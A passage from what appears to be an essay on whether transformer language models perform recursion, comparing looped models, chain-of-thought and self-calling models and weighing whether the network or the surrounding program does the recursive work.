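| System | Right results | Real intermediate steps | One rule reused | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of an ordinary transformer | Over a few steps | In some small networks | No | No |
| Looped model with a fixed number of runs | Depends on the task | Not shown | Same weights, but one rule not shown | No |
| Looped networks of Kohli and colleagues | Up to 19 hops after training on 12 | Shown for two hops | Probably | Yes, until extra runs do harm |
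| Model that writes out its steps | Until errors build up | If changing a step changes the answer | Possible, with the same weights for every token | Yes, within the limits of text and accuracy |
| Model that calls fresh copies | Until errors build up | If the caller uses the returned values | Possible, with the same weights in every call | Yes, within the limits of memory and accuracy |

### Whether the surrounding program does the recursion

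A critic can object that the last of these systems passes because its program, rather than its network, seems to do the recursion. The program stores the unfinished texts, starts the new ones and returns the results, while the network answers a series of small questions.

The objection is correct for some systems. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues greatly improved several models' accuracy on chains of eight functions by having a program run the model on one function at a time, pass along each result and choose the next function. The procedure would be the same with a pocket calculator in place of the network, so the program, not the network, did the chaining.

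When the model writes the requests itself, however, the network determines whether to divide a problem, which part to pass on and how to use the result. The program only sets texts aside, starts new ones and inserts answers, and it could do the same for factorials, Boolean expressions or proofs. The Python interpreter does a similar job for a recursive factorial program by keeping the stack and returning each value to the right place. Programmers still call the factorial program recursive because it contains the rule for computing a factorial from a smaller one.

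Replacing each part in turn could show whether the rule is in the network or in the program that handles calls. If the system still solves its problems with a different general-purpose program, but not with a network that lacks the relevant training, the rule is in the network. For the chains of eight functions, the test would place the rule in the program, because any device that can add could replace the network, while a program that passed the functions on in the wrong order would produce the wrong result.

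The critic might correctly reply that the stack distinguishes a recursive process from an iterative one, and that the stack is still outside the network. This is a good reason to say that the network and the program perform recursion together. It doesn't show that the program performs recursion alone, because the program needs the network to determine what to put on the stack.

If the objection required all repetition to come from the network's weights, it would exclude too much. By the same standard, a recursive program on a laptop would not count, because it depends on a processor that keeps fetching the next instruction. A looped transformer's weights define the block, but ordinary code runs it again, and in the experiments by Kohli and colleagues the researchers chose the thresholds for stopping. With chain of thought, ordinary code appends each token and runs the network again.

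The objection does rule out the common claim that a transformer can evaluate expressions of any depth because it is Turing complete, since the network can take the necessary steps only as part of a larger system. It is also a mistake to apply the limits of one pass to a model that writes out its reasoning. Qwen 3, for example, could solve the layered rule problems reliably only when it wrote out its steps. Its weights are the same either way, so whether Qwen 3 can perform deduction depends on whether it may write out its reasoning.
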